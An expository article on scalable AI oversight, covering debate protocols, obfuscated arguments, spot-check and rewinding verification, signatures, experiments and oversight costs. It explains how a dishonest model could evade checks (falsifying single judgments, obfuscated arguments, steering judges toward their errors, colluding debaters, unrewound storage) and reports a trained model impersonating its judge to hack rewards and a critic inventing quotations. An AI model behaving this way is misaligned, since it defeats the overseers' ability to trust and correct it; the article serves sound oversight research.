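People can question a lawyer but can't write the lawyer's judgment down as a polynomial, so the proofs for written-down computations don't help here. A general method for checking work that depends on human judgment therefore has to relativize, meaning it must still work when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers.

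Shamir proved that every computation with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. The theorem does not relativize. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that it is false for computations that can query a black box.

Suppose a model claims that a lawyer would approve all 10,000 clauses of a contract, but the lawyer would object to one. The model can send exactly the messages an honest model would send about a flawless contract, so the overseer can expose the lie only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause. If that clause could be anywhere, the overseer has a 1% chance of finding it with 100 questions. A second model that can predict the lawyer's answers can name the bad clause, and the overseer then needs to ask only one question. The overseer doesn't have to trust the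 second model either, because if the lawyer approves the clause it names, the first model wins. This argument assumes only that the lawyer answers questions, so it relativizes.

### Halving a disagreement

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for AI safety. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train the models by having them play this game. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE.

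The basic protocol is a search by halving. In the running example, Alice, the first model, goes through the 10,000 judgments in order, keeps a count of the faults found so far, and reports a total of three. Bob, the second model, does the same and counts four, because Alice missed one at judgment 6,213.

1. Alice states the count after judgment 5,000, which is 2. Bob agrees, so the mistake is in the second half.
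2. Alice states the count after judgment 7,500, which is also 2. Bob's count is 3, so Bob picks judgments 5,001 to 7,500.
3. They keep halving. After 14 rounds, only judgment 6,213 is left, and Alice's count is 2 both before and after it.
4. A lawyer looks at that clause and finds a fault, so Bob wins.

The lawyer makes one judgment for $10, instead of 10,000 for $100,000.

Bob can always find the mistake because Alice's count is right at the start of the disputed stretch and wrong at its end. If her count is right at the midpoint, he picks the second half, and otherwise he picks the first, so the new stretch also starts right and ends wrong. If all of Alice's work is correct, a dishonest Bob can only lead the lawyer to a step that she got right.

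Only the lawyer saves work. Alice and Bob each have to predict the lawyer's answers to all 10,000 questions.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call such a debate doubly efficient if the verifier also does much less work than the debaters.

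Their theorems concern a computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory, and asks people questions of length l:

| Human answers | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed | Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed | Cross-examination, with a proposed solution | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
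| Random | Cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

O(1) means that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation. In cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a mistake, and the verifier checks only that step. The debaters can also question independent copies of each other that haven't seen the earlier messages, which makes it harder to lie consistently. In the third row, Alice also proposes the solution, such as a research plan, and the computation checks it. The honest debater then needs the solution as an input, because finding it could take far longer than T steps.

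The honest side always wins when human answers are fixed. If the answers are random, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens this gap.

At each step of the protocol for random answers, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes to a question, and the two debaters jointly draw a random number that decides which answer the computation uses. Bob can stop the debate at any step. The verifier then asks many people that step's question and rules for Alice if the share who say yes is close enough to her stated probability. In an example about reviewing research on caffeine and learning, Alice might leave out a study because three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge that one study.

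A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ always changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. Without this stability, Alice could shift every probability by an amount too small to detect and still change the result.

If 10,000 judgments each come out favorable with probability 2/3 and the majority decides, K is about 6, because the probabilities must fall by 1/6, to 1/2, before the majority is in doubt. K is much larger if the contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 judgments are favorable. The contract then passes 90% of the time if each judgment has a 0.001% chance of being unfavorable, but only 37% of the time if that chance is 0.01%. K is therefore at least 5,900 and K² at least about 35 million, far more than the 10,000 judgments the debate was meant to avoid. The method of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras saves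 work only if K is well below √T.

The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the protocol requires about 20 million human judgments on the disputed step, 2,000 times the number that go into an answer in the running example. The theorem for random answers therefore shows how the amount of work grows, but it doesn't show how much a real debate would require.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts everything a judge has to read, not just the human judgments. For a computation by a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion gates. Thirty of these give the location of the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three are its claimed output and two inputs. In general, the judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before, can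 be influenced by at most 2^ℓ different bits, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, ℓ must be at least log₂(n). These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems guarantee that an honest debater can win, but not that either debater will be honest. Developers hope training will produce honesty because honesty is a winning strategy, but training might instead settle on a strategy that beats only the current opponent. Two copies of one model might also share a false belief that neither would challenge, or cooperate against the judge. These problems matter most after training. Under the plan of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, no person takes part at that stage, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

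Both debaters also need to be capable enough. To catch Alice, Bob must be able to redo each step and predict how a person would judge it, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that this may attribute too much power to AI systems. If Bob mispredicts the lawyer on 1% of the 10,000 steps, there are 100 steps where Bob could see a mistake that the lawyer wouldn't. An honest Bob who stops the debate at one of those steps loses, even if Alice made a real mistake elsewhere.

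A third premise is that the work breaks into steps that a person can judge. A model may reach an answer through a short computation that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of that computation people can judge may be far too long for the model to write out. Doubly-efficient debate requires the model to write out all of it, even though the judge will look at only one step.

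Finally, the judge has to be right about that step. The theorems define a correct answer as whatever follows from the judge's judgments, so a debate can't do better than a full inspection by the same judge. But it can make the judge's errors easier to exploit. If a lawyer acting as judge misjudges 1% of steps, a random spot check will rarely land on one of them, but a dishonest debater can base its case on one and steer the debate there. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can tolerate a judge who gives wrong answers to some questions.

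*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on human-judged debates in which one side's arguments contained a cognitive bias. Of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a debater's story, two chose the biased side, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). Eight judges are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge. Judges who alluded to the bias in their written comments sided with the biased debater about as often as those who noticed nothing.

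### Obfuscated arguments

If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters explore only part of it. Alice divides a question into smaller claims, Bob picks one to challenge, Alice divides that one, and so on until a person can judge the remaining claim. The debaters then have no complete record to compare, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing which smaller claim is false.

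Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they knew of no fix. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call such obfuscated arguments the main way a debate could fail to match the result of a full human inspection.

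In one example, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Alice then divides whichever range Bob picks into ten again. If Bob guesses, he has a 1/10 chance of picking the range with the factor in each round, and a one in a million chance of doing so six times in a row.

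The judge can't believe Bob just because he says there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In this case, the judge could ask for the Miller-Rabin test instead, but most hard questions may have no such test.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the mistake:

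1. Alice divides the question into q smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice divides that claim in turn, and Bob estimates the new probabilities. Alice gains if these imply a change in the direction Alice predicted and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. At the last level, a person's judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

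If Alice's answer needs ten claims to be true and neither side can tell which one is false, Bob can give each claim a probability of 90% and still be certain that the answer is wrong. When Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing.

When Alice is honest and all ten claims are true, a dishonest Bob can again give each claim a probability of 90% and reject the answer, and Alice can show only that one estimate was off by 0.1. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions are less sensitive to small errors in each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if answering each claim wrongly with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If all ten claims must be true, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of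 a large number of studies support a drug and the majority decides, ρ is 4, because overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies. A July 2026 revision uses this definition to correct an error in the original theorem.

The theorem has one guarantee for each side when the argument has d levels:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every claim, and has a ρ-stable decomposition, Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
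- For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that keeps Alice's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Bob's strategy is a circuit of size O(q2^(3q)nd²/η²) that can consult Alice's model at every gate, where n is the length of the question.

The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so the protocol is conservative. An honest Alice loses if her only argument is unstable, just as a dishonest Alice would.

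This rewards honesty only if η is smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about 0.001 with ρ = 4 and four levels. The factor 2^(3q) is about 17 million with only eight claims per level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, which makes the amount of computation polynomial but not necessarily practical. Their proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way.

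*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides the question into claims and states which are true. Bob computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a claim at random, with more weight on claims that matter more, and the debate continues on it. Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument, but he doesn't need to know which claims are false.

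If Alice's answer is wrong, a person finds a false claim at the end of the debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose an answer rests on a majority of 99 claims, each of which rests on a majority of 99 judgments, for 9,801 judgments in all. If every majority is two-thirds, ρ is just under 4, so one debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/16. Forty-seven debates expose it at least 95% of the time and take 47 human judgments. At $10 each, those cost $470, compared with about $98,000 for all 9,801. A majority of 50 to 49 would be far too sensitive, because one error could overturn it.

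This guarantee holds for each question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with black-box access to human judgment. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d queries. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict this, because Bob's predictions count as queries. For a contract in which all 10,000 judgments must be favorable, ρ^d is 10,000, so someone has to consider every clause, but Bob can do this instead of the lawyer.

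### Experiments with model and human judges

In most debate experiments, the models exchange short arguments about a whole answer, and the judge reads all of them instead of checking one disputed step. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

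*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's score over consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. This pattern is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the judge didn't need to read the later rounds.

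Training is a harder test, because the models learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge gave higher rewards while the answers became less accurate.

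When the same model also learned to write critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterward. The baseline reached 72.6%, and a model trained with the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate training worked only because critiques were limited to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, the critic learned to invent quotations. Debate training also took more steps, and the judge voted eight times on each solution.

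The judge in this experiment had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Even if the critic pointed out a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong. This loses some of the advantage debate has in the theorems, where the judge only has to check one step.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people. It reports 507 judgments by non-experts on debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but changed little after a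 consultancy session, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges used weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges had less room to improve, since they started at about 85%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Each debater wrote at most three 100-word arguments, so a human judge had at most 600 words to read. That takes a few minutes, about as long as one $10 judgment in the running example. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is much less reliable than the judge in the theorems. If every judge had that accuracy on every question and their errors were independent, it would take about 115 judges, at a cost of $1,150, for the majority vote to be right 95% of the time. People who share a misconception tend to make the same error, though, and adding more of their votes would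 not correct it.

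## Checking one untrusted model when the work depends on human judgment

A debate between two models protects the overseer only if one of them is truthful and can find the other's mistakes. When both are copies of one system, the overseer may have no model to rely on. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues ask what a single untrusted model can prove about work that depends on human judgment. For some kinds of work, a few hundred human judgments are enough to check the model's claim, but no method works for every kind.

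### One altered judgment among 10,000

As in the debate example, suppose a lawyer would object to exactly one of a contract's 10,000 clauses. A single dishonest model can falsely report that the lawyer would approve that clause and act honestly otherwise. The overseer can then expose the lie only by asking the lawyer about that clause, without knowing which one it is. To accept flawless contracts at least 95% of the time and flawed ones at most 5% of the time, the overseer has to ask at least 9,000 questions, which cost $90,000.

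*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem about random oracles, whose answers are independent coin tosses, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. For any number of steps t, the paper constructs a computation of t steps that no verifier can check with far fewer than t oracle queries. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length and needs protection only against provers with limited computing power. Limiting the prover's power makes very short proofs possible for ordinary computations, but it doesn't help here, because the model can deceive the verifier by following the honest instructions with one answer changed, which takes no more computation than being honest.

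A second theorem is about claims that a solution exists, such as the claim that some design passes every test an oracle applies. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for some of these claims, no proof can be much shorter than the solution itself.

Both theorems describe the hardest cases. They may not apply if a computation's output doesn't depend on single answers from the oracle, or if those answers have a structure or a signature that the verifier can use.

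### Why robustness makes spot checks work

A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. Its output can therefore be wrong only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are false. If the model has to write down all its answers in advance, then by the rule of three, about 3/ε random checks expose a wrong output 95% of the time.

For example, suppose a contract passes if a majority of 10,000 judgments are favorable, but 6,667 are unfavorable. To claim that it passes, the model has to falsify at least 1,667 answers, or one in six. Seventeen random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer, and they cost $170 instead of $100,000. If ε is 1%, the overseer needs about 300 checks, which cost $3,000. At 0.1% the checks cost about $30,000, and at 0.01%, where a single judgment can decide the outcome, random checking saves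 almost nothing.

The conclusion is stronger than the one an overseer can draw from sampling a policy's outputs, since a policy can pass that check and still fail on a small share of outputs. Here, a small share of false answers does no harm because it doesn't change the output.

To save money, the overseer also needs a model that can predict what the lawyer would say, as the debaters must. In the theory, an honest prover queries the oracle for every answer. If the model needed a lawyer to answer all 10,000 questions, the overseer would spend the full $100,000 before the checking began.

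### Checking the questions as well as the answers

Spot checks fail if the model can choose its own questions. It could replace "Does clause 40 contradict clause 12?" with a question that has a harmless true answer, and the lawyer would confirm that answer every time. The model also has to prove that it asked the questions the procedure requires and that the claimed output follows from the answers.

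If every question depends only on the contract, choosing the questions takes no human judgment, and a layer-by-layer proof can show that the sampled questions are the right ones. But a question often depends on earlier answers. If the lawyer decides that a definition covers subsidiaries, the next question may be whether the liability clause should cover them too. Proving that this is the right question then depends on the lawyer's judgment about the definition.

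Chen and colleagues handle this by sorting the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The first proof shows that the output follows from the listed answers. Each later proof moves down a level and shows that the answers to the sampled questions there follow from the answers below. The process ends when the only questions left depend on the contract alone.

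These are interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. Each proof guarantees only that the sampled entries fit some list close to the true one. Many lists are that close, so a dishonest model could use a different one in each proof. To prevent this, the model has to send a checksum of each level's list at the start. Two different lists that are both close to the true one always have different checksums, so the model has to use the same list in every proof.

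Cryptography simplifies the protocol. The model sends a hash of its whole list of questions and answers. It then gives a succinct argument that it has a list with this hash, and that the computation, run with the listed answers, produces exactly the listed questions and the claimed output. The overseer opens 2/ε random entries and asks the lawyer those questions. With ε = 1%, that is 200 questions, and a list with more than 1% false answers passes with probability at most 13.5%.

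The table shows how resource use grows, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and security parameters. The computation has an input of length n and makes ℓ queries to the oracle, and D is the depth of the circuit that describes the computation.

| Setting | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | ε-robust |
| Questions in d levels | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | ε-robust |
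| Questions may depend on earlier answers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | ε-robust, secure hash function |
| Low-degree oracle | n | 1 | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a certain lattice problem is hard |

All four results also require the circuit to have a short, regular description. The first two hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's time grows with ℓ.

### Oracles that follow a polynomial

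The last row of the table needs no robustness. Suppose an oracle answers every question x with x², modulo 101, and a computation asks it questions 3 and 5. The true answers are 9 and 25. The model commits to two polynomials:

- G(z) = 2z + 1, which gives the questions 3 and 5 at z = 1 and z = 2.
- F(z) = 4z² + 4z + 1, which gives the answers 9 and 25 at the same points.

If the model is honest, F(z) is the oracle's answer to question G(z) for every z, not just for 1 and 2. To claim that the second answer is 26, the model has to commit to a different polynomial, such as 4z² + 5z. The verifier picks a random point, say z = 10, where G gives 21, and asks the oracle question 21. The oracle answers 441, but the false polynomial gives 450, and these differ modulo 101 (37 and 46). Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the verifier misses the lie with probability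 at most 2/101. With a much larger range of numbers, one query is enough to check a list of any practical length.

However, question 21 was not part of the computation. A lawyer can judge clauses 3 and 5, but a random point on the line through them doesn't correspond to any clause the lawyer could judge. The method suits databases better, because a standard construction extends any table of data to a low-degree polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts still has to evaluate that polynomial at points between the table's entries. Chen and colleagues count each evaluation as a single query, although its value generally depends on the entire table.

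### Rewinding the model

An overseer who runs a model on their own machine can save its state and restore it later, which nobody can do with a human witness. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to check robust computations without cryptography. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The overseer reads the description of the computation once and stores a processed copy.
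2. The model carries out the computation and records every answer and intermediate result. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code but doesn't send it.
3. The overseer saves the model's state.
4. The overseer asks for one entry of the encoded record, restores the saved state, asks for another entry, and so on.
5. From these entries and a few further rounds of the same kind, the overseer checks that the record describes a complete run with the claimed output.
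6. The overseer picks about 1.8/ε judgments at random, recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record, and puts the questions to the lawyer.

A wrong output passes with probability at most 1/3, and three runs with fresh random choices reduce this to 1/27.

Restoring the model's saved state before each request replaces the fingerprint. A false record has to break a rule somewhere, for example by listing an output that doesn't follow from its inputs. But if the model had information about which entries the overseer had already seen, it could generate the next one to fit them. After a restore, the model has no information about the other requests, so each reply depends only on the saved state and the current request. All the replies therefore come from one fixed record, as if the model had written it down beforehand.

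Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating model has storage that the overseer doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write files, call web services or exchange messages with other copies has such storage, so the overseer has to cut all of it off during the check. The state that the overseer saves and restores must also include the model's source of random numbers. An outside auditor who can reach a model only through its developer's servers can't enforce these conditions.

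In return, the guarantee holds however much computing power the model has. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that are still under review. If correct, these results would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard some problems are, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

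The first step, preprocessing, takes time roughly proportional to the size of the whole computation. The overseer can't skip it in general, because two circuits that differ in one gate can give different outputs. Afterward, each check takes time that grows only with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε. In the running example, preprocessing once would be enough for all million contracts if they shared one procedure. If every contract had its own procedure, the overseer would have to preprocess each one, and checking would save human judgments but little or no computation. Circuits with a short, regular description need no preprocessing.

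### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. In place of a human judge, they used a small classifier that identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time from only six bright pixels of an image. The computation runs this classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checks whether it picks a given digit for a majority of them. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million.

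The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. The number stayed the same because it depends only on ε, which was about 0.3 throughout. At the largest size, a direct evaluation needs 840,000 times as many queries.

The savings in computing time were much smaller:

| Views | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, relative to direct evaluation |
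|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times |
| About 1 million | 0.24 milliseconds | 4 times |
| About 4 million | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.2 times |
| About 17 million | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times |
| About 67 million | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times |

The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes. But this comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If each answer cost $10, checking 76 of them would be worthwhile even with only 256 views.

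The experiment is weak evidence of how often real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which ε was at least 1/8 with 256 views. They calculated ε from the complete set of answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They also note that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the computations in this experiment did neither. Their circuits were also regular enough to need no preprocessing. Finally, the protocol doesn't count the work of restoring a saved state, although restoring a large model requires copying its state before every request.

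In a second test, on a computation without an oracle, rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than a leading cryptographic proof system. The prover no longer had to hash its record, and it needed a smaller safety margin because a cheating model gets one attempt per run, while someone forging a cryptographic proof can retry in private.

### Proofs that anyone can check

The protocols for robust computations convince only the overseer who picks the random checks, so a regulator or customer who doesn't trust that overseer would have to rerun the protocols. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) show why it is hard to make one proof that convinces everyone. If a fixed public rule determines which 300 of 10,000 judgments a verifier will check, a dishonest model can report those 300 truthfully and falsify the other 9,700. If the public parameters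 are much shorter than the input, even a majority vote, which is robust when the margin is wide, has no publicly checkable proof for a verifier that makes few queries and uses no randomness. Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs for robust computations therefore use a secret key to hide which answers the verifier will check.

Signatures avoid this problem. In October 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proposed that whoever answers a question should digitally sign the question and answer together. The model collects the signed answers and proves that it holds a record in which every signature is valid and the computation leads to the claimed output. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so a succinct argument can cover the entire record. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. A dishonest model would have to forge a signature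 to change even one judgment.

Goldwasser and Kalai independently reached the same idea in November and extended it so that an AI agent can update a short proof after every step without going back over earlier steps. This also works for robust computations, but every certified intermediate result must be robust, not just the final one. That requirement is much stricter. In a majority vote, for example, one false answer changes the running count even when it can't change the winner.

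Signatures also protect privacy. An employer would have to see an employee's medical records to check a physician's judgment about them by asking again. With signed judgments, the employer can verify that the employee is fit for work and learn nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that without signatures or a similar aid, no method can verify every computation that uses an oracle while revealing nothing else.

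For the contracts, however, a lawyer still has to make all 10,000 judgments, at a cost of $100,000, because every answer needs a real signature and the model can't use predictions instead. The saving from signatures goes to everyone who checks the result later. Signatures therefore suit laboratories and databases, which produce their answers anyway, better than experts who have to be hired to produce them.

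The verifier also has to trust the signers to keep their keys secret and sign only genuine answers. A signature shows only who gave an answer, so a signed answer can still be wrong. The theorems treat the oracle as a fixed function, but a person may answer the same question differently on different days. A model could then repeat a question until it got a favorable answer and present only that one. To prevent this, the signers would have to keep a record of the questions they had already answered.

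### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that a few wrong answers could overturn isn't very meaningful. This is a good reason to prefer robust procedures, but it doesn't guarantee that a given question has one. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet the assumption.

Votes and averages are the best candidates. For a vote with fixed questions, the overseer doesn't have to assume a value for ε, because the model's list shows the margin. If the list has 6,667 favorable answers and the true number is at most 5,000, at least 1,667 entries must be false. If the list has only 5,010 favorable answers, ten false entries could have decided the vote, and the overseer needs about 2,600 checks. Close results take more checks, but the overseer can see that in advance.

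Procedures in which one answer determines the later questions are more fragile. Suppose the first question is which country's law governs the contract. If the model answers it falsely, it can then truthfully answer thousands of questions about the wrong law. Only the first answer counts toward ε, so the computation isn't robust even if it ends in a lopsided vote. Redundancy can fix this. If more than 200 lawyers answer the first question and the majority decides, 100 false answers, or 1% of 10,000, can't change the choice of law. The overseer doesn't have to pay all the lawyers, because the model can predict their answers and the overseer can spot-check the predictions.

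Security reviews are much harder to make robust. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and is safe only if none of them contains an exploitable flaw. If exactly one does, checking 300 functions at random finds it 3% of the time. Spot checks work when at least 1% of the functions are flawed, but a careful attacker would leave only one flawed function. If the model instead claims that the program is unsafe and names the flawed function, a single judgment can confirm the claim.

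Asking several people and taking the majority doesn't protect a security review from a dishonest model, although Chen and colleagues suggest it could make many tasks robust. With three experts per function, the model has to falsify two of 30,000 judgments to hide the flaw, instead of one of 10,000. To find a false judgment 95% of the time, the overseer now needs about 23,300 random checks instead of 9,500. The extra experts do protect against honest mistakes, if they don't all make the same ones, but a dishonest model can concentrate its lies on one function.

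Asking broader questions doesn't help either, unless experts can judge many functions together faster than one by one. Suppose each question covers 100 randomly chosen functions. One flaw then changes the right answer to 1% of the questions, so 300 checks are enough. If an expert has to examine all 100 functions to answer each question, those checks take 30,000 examinations, three times as many as a full review. Checking takes less work than a full review only if a flaw leaves traces in many places that people can notice separately. Some flaws leave such traces, but an attacker would avoid those flaws.

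Even for robust tasks, the protocols reject the output as soon as one of the model's sampled predictions differs from the lawyer's answer. An honest model that mispredicts 1% of the judgments passes 300 checks about 5% of the time. An overseer could allow for such mistakes by counting disagreements, as an auditor does when two graders differ, but the computation would have to be more robust. With ε = 10%, for example, an overseer who makes 62 checks and rejects the output after three or more disagreements keeps the chances of wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it at 5% or less each. If the overseer made no allowance for mispredictions, 29 checks would be enough.

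All of these protocols also need a written procedure that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Such a procedure is easy to write for counting votes. It is harder to write for deciding whether a long contract serves a client's interests, because someone would first have to break the decision into small judgments that together give the right answer. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks for which nobody can write such a procedure is an open problem.

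## What the results imply for the cost of oversight

Random samples, debates and spot checks each reduce a different part of the cost of oversight. One formula shows how the parts fit together:

total cost = F + A × (J × p + c)

F is the one-time cost of setting up the check, such as writing the procedure that specifies which questions to ask. A is the number of answers the overseer audits, J is the number of human judgments per audited answer, and p is the price of a judgment. c is the price of the extra computation models do for each audited answer, such as writing out a record of their steps. In the running example, a full review has A = 1,000,000, J = 10,000 and p = $10, which gives $100 billion.

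| Method | Reduces | Increases |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A | Nothing, but some failures may remain |
| Estimating behavior from the weights | A | F, for finding an explanation of the network |
| Help from the model's owner | The auditor's share of A | The owner's share of A |
| Formal proofs | J, where rules can replace judgments | F, for writing the rules, and c |
| Debate | J | c, for two models |
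| Spot checks of robust work | J | F and c |
| Model judges | p | The number of wrong judgments |

Proofs that a server ran the right model are missing from the table because they save the overseer computation but no judgments.

### Pricing the running example

An overseer who wants 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of answers are wrong needs about 3,000 audits that find no errors, by the rule of three. These audits cost $300 million if lawyers make all 10,000 judgments behind each answer.

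If the work is 1%-robust, a wrong answer depends on more than 100 false judgments, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To make up for the 5% of wrong answers these checks miss, the overseer audits about 3,150 answers instead of 3,000. That takes 945,000 judgments, which cost about $9.5 million and would occupy 40 lawyers for a year.

The model also has to predict all 10,000 judgments for each audited answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500 for each prediction, each prediction costs one cent at that price, so c is $100 per answer.

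Two models make these predictions in a debate, so c is $200. One judgment can settle a debate, but the overseer might pay five lawyers to judge the disputed step and go with the majority.

| Method | Answers audited | Judgments per answer | Price of judgments | Price of extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion | None |
| Random sampling | 3,000 | 10,000 | $300 million | None |
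| Sampling and spot checks | 3,150 | 300 | $9.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Sampling and debate | 3,000 | 5 | $0.15 million | $0.6 million |

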